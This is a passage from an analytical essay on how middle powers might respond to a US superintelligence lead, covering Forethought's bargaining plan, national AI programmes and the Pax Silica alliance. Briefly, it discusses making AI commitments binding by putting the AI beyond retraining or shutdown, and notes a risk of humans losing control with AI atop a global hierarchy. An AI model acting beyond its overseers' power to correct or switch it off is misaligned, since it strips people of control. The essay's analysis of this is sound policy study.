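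### Forethought's plan

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 plan published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson argues that middle powers should help the United States but demand benefits in return early. He expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but he is not certain, and he argues that this uncertainty gives allies leverage. They should insist on buying the best AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could make the supply harder to cut off by hosting American companies' data centres, relying on the companies' products enough to be valuable customers, and buying large stakes in them.

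Davidson thinks access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI has to work with factories, suppliers and skilled people, most of which are outside the United States, and the makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small share of the gains. This is plausible for the next few years, but less so if AI learns to design and run factories full of robots. Davidson therefore advises middle powers to build such factories too.

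He warns that the United States could otherwise end up producing 99 percent of the world's output, up from about a quarter today. If other economies grew by 3 percent a year, this would take about 24 years with US growth of 30 percent a year, or between eight and nine years if the US economy doubled every year. Other governments would therefore see economic dominance coming. They might get much less warning of military dominance, which does not require the leader to outproduce everyone.

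Davidson proposes that the allies threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China if Washington refused them access. This seems unlikely to work, because the main suppliers are badly placed to make the threat. Taiwan would be arming the state that claims it, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. The Netherlands is further from China, but it has already limited its sales there to suit Washington. Davidson also suggests that allies demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word. An American president would be very reluctant to agree, and an ally that used it would be attacking a nuclear power.

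The second part of the plan is for when leverage runs out. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence refuse to help anyone crush them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, so it would lose little unless it wanted to control other countries.

Davidson himself raises the main objection, which is that the promise binds only if the United States cannot retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. That would mean permanently giving machines a large share of American political and military power. Outsiders would also need to know that no group of Americans could ever regain control, and he compares checking this to predicting "who would win this civil war". His smaller requests seem much more useful. Allies could ask now to see the rules for the AI that the American government uses, and press for military AI that obeys international law.

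Forethought's plan is better than the Vassal's Wager because the ally tries to get something in return before its help stops mattering. The plan's weakness is that allies have the most leverage now, when most of their governments don't yet think they need it. Davidson also worries that alerting those governments could speed up the race, and that a world with more strong states could have more wars.

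### National programmes and joint projects

Many governments already want their own AI, mostly for ordinary economic reasons. Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital fund, according to Liu, and Vietnam hopes to raise its share of global chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. These are sensible industrial policies, but they do little to check a superpower. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. Segal warns that if AI starts improving itself, middle powers may never catch up.

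Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes how states other than the United States and China become dependent if they use American or Chinese AI, and fall behind if they avoid it. It proposes that these states pool their resources and build advanced AI together. This would be the closest thing to external balancing in AI, but it is still a proposal.

Liu thinks full self-reliance is impossible and prefers small groups of countries that each make a part the others need. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts of the light-based components used in advanced AI chips. A country that bullied any member of such a group would suffer for it. But since one of the companies in this example is American, the arrangement could hardly free the other countries from American pressure.

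Some states have tried to influence the rules instead. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues and mediate between them. This hedging would stop working if one power no longer had to compete for their support.

### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Far more governments have chosen to align with the United States. Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India joined in February, according to Business Standard's *India joins Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. Startmag's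 *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* also lists Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Argentina, among others. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the Pax Silica declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that adds no new chip policies. Members get "concierge" help buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, but the declaration cannot guarantee them the best models because it is non-binding. A separate statement, with 35 signatories by August, favours policies that promote growth over strict regulation of AI.

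A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies, called for stronger enforcement of national rules protecting them, and proposed five working groups. The EU and the Netherlands did not sign, although the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Washington had announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it the government had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

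Pax Silica looks more like ordinary bargaining than the Vassal's Wager. Two of its members, India and the UAE, also belong to BRICS, and India still relies heavily on Russian weapons. Economic gain explains most of the membership, though fear of China also motivates Japan and India. Chatham House describes the UAE as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the country used its money and energy to win access to advanced models and a large American-backed data centre project.

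Members also object to bad terms. The UAE, India and Singapore complained about an earlier American rule that would have kept them at least a generation behind the best AI chips, and the Trump administration dropped it in 2025. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub. Domestic division can therefore hinder alignment with the United States as well as resistance to it.

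A country could gradually come to depend on American AI without ever deciding to take that risk. Once its hospitals, banks and army run on American AI, switching to another supplier may do it more harm than granting almost any concession Washington could ask for.

### Growing, arming and retaliating

The comparison with 1991 is weakest on what other states could do once one country was dominant. Under American primacy, they could still grow and arm, as China did, and Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with decisive AI superiority might be able to hold back other states' economies, find and sabotage their weapons programmes, and disable their arsenals.

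AI could also weaken the usual means by which weaker states catch up. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) notes that the theory traces national power to population, the economy and political capacity, and that AI affects all three. If machines replaced most workers and soldiers, India's 1.4 billion people would no longer help it much in becoming a great power.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even very advanced military AI would leave important limits on what force can achieve politically. The United States learned this from the insurgency in Iraq. But that war was expensive largely because occupation takes so many soldiers. If machines could watch and police the population, a country's size would protect it much less. The remaining limits would matter much less to a leading state that wanted only obedience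 than to one that wanted willing cooperation.

Most American allies ignored the neorealists' warning that American intentions could change, but they could still begin to rearm when those intentions did change. The same warning would be far more serious for a state facing another country's decisive AI lead, because if it ignored the warning, it might have no later chance to respond. This greater danger doesn't make early resistance more likely, since free-riding, local rivalries and disbelief would still hinder it.

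Allies may also not know whom they are trusting. Private companies build the leading American models, and Segal notes that nobody has settled whether the companies or the state should govern AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a decisive lead to replace anarchy with hierarchy, but add that if humans lost control of the AI, it could end up at the top of that hierarchy. An ally's long friendship with Washington would then matter very little.
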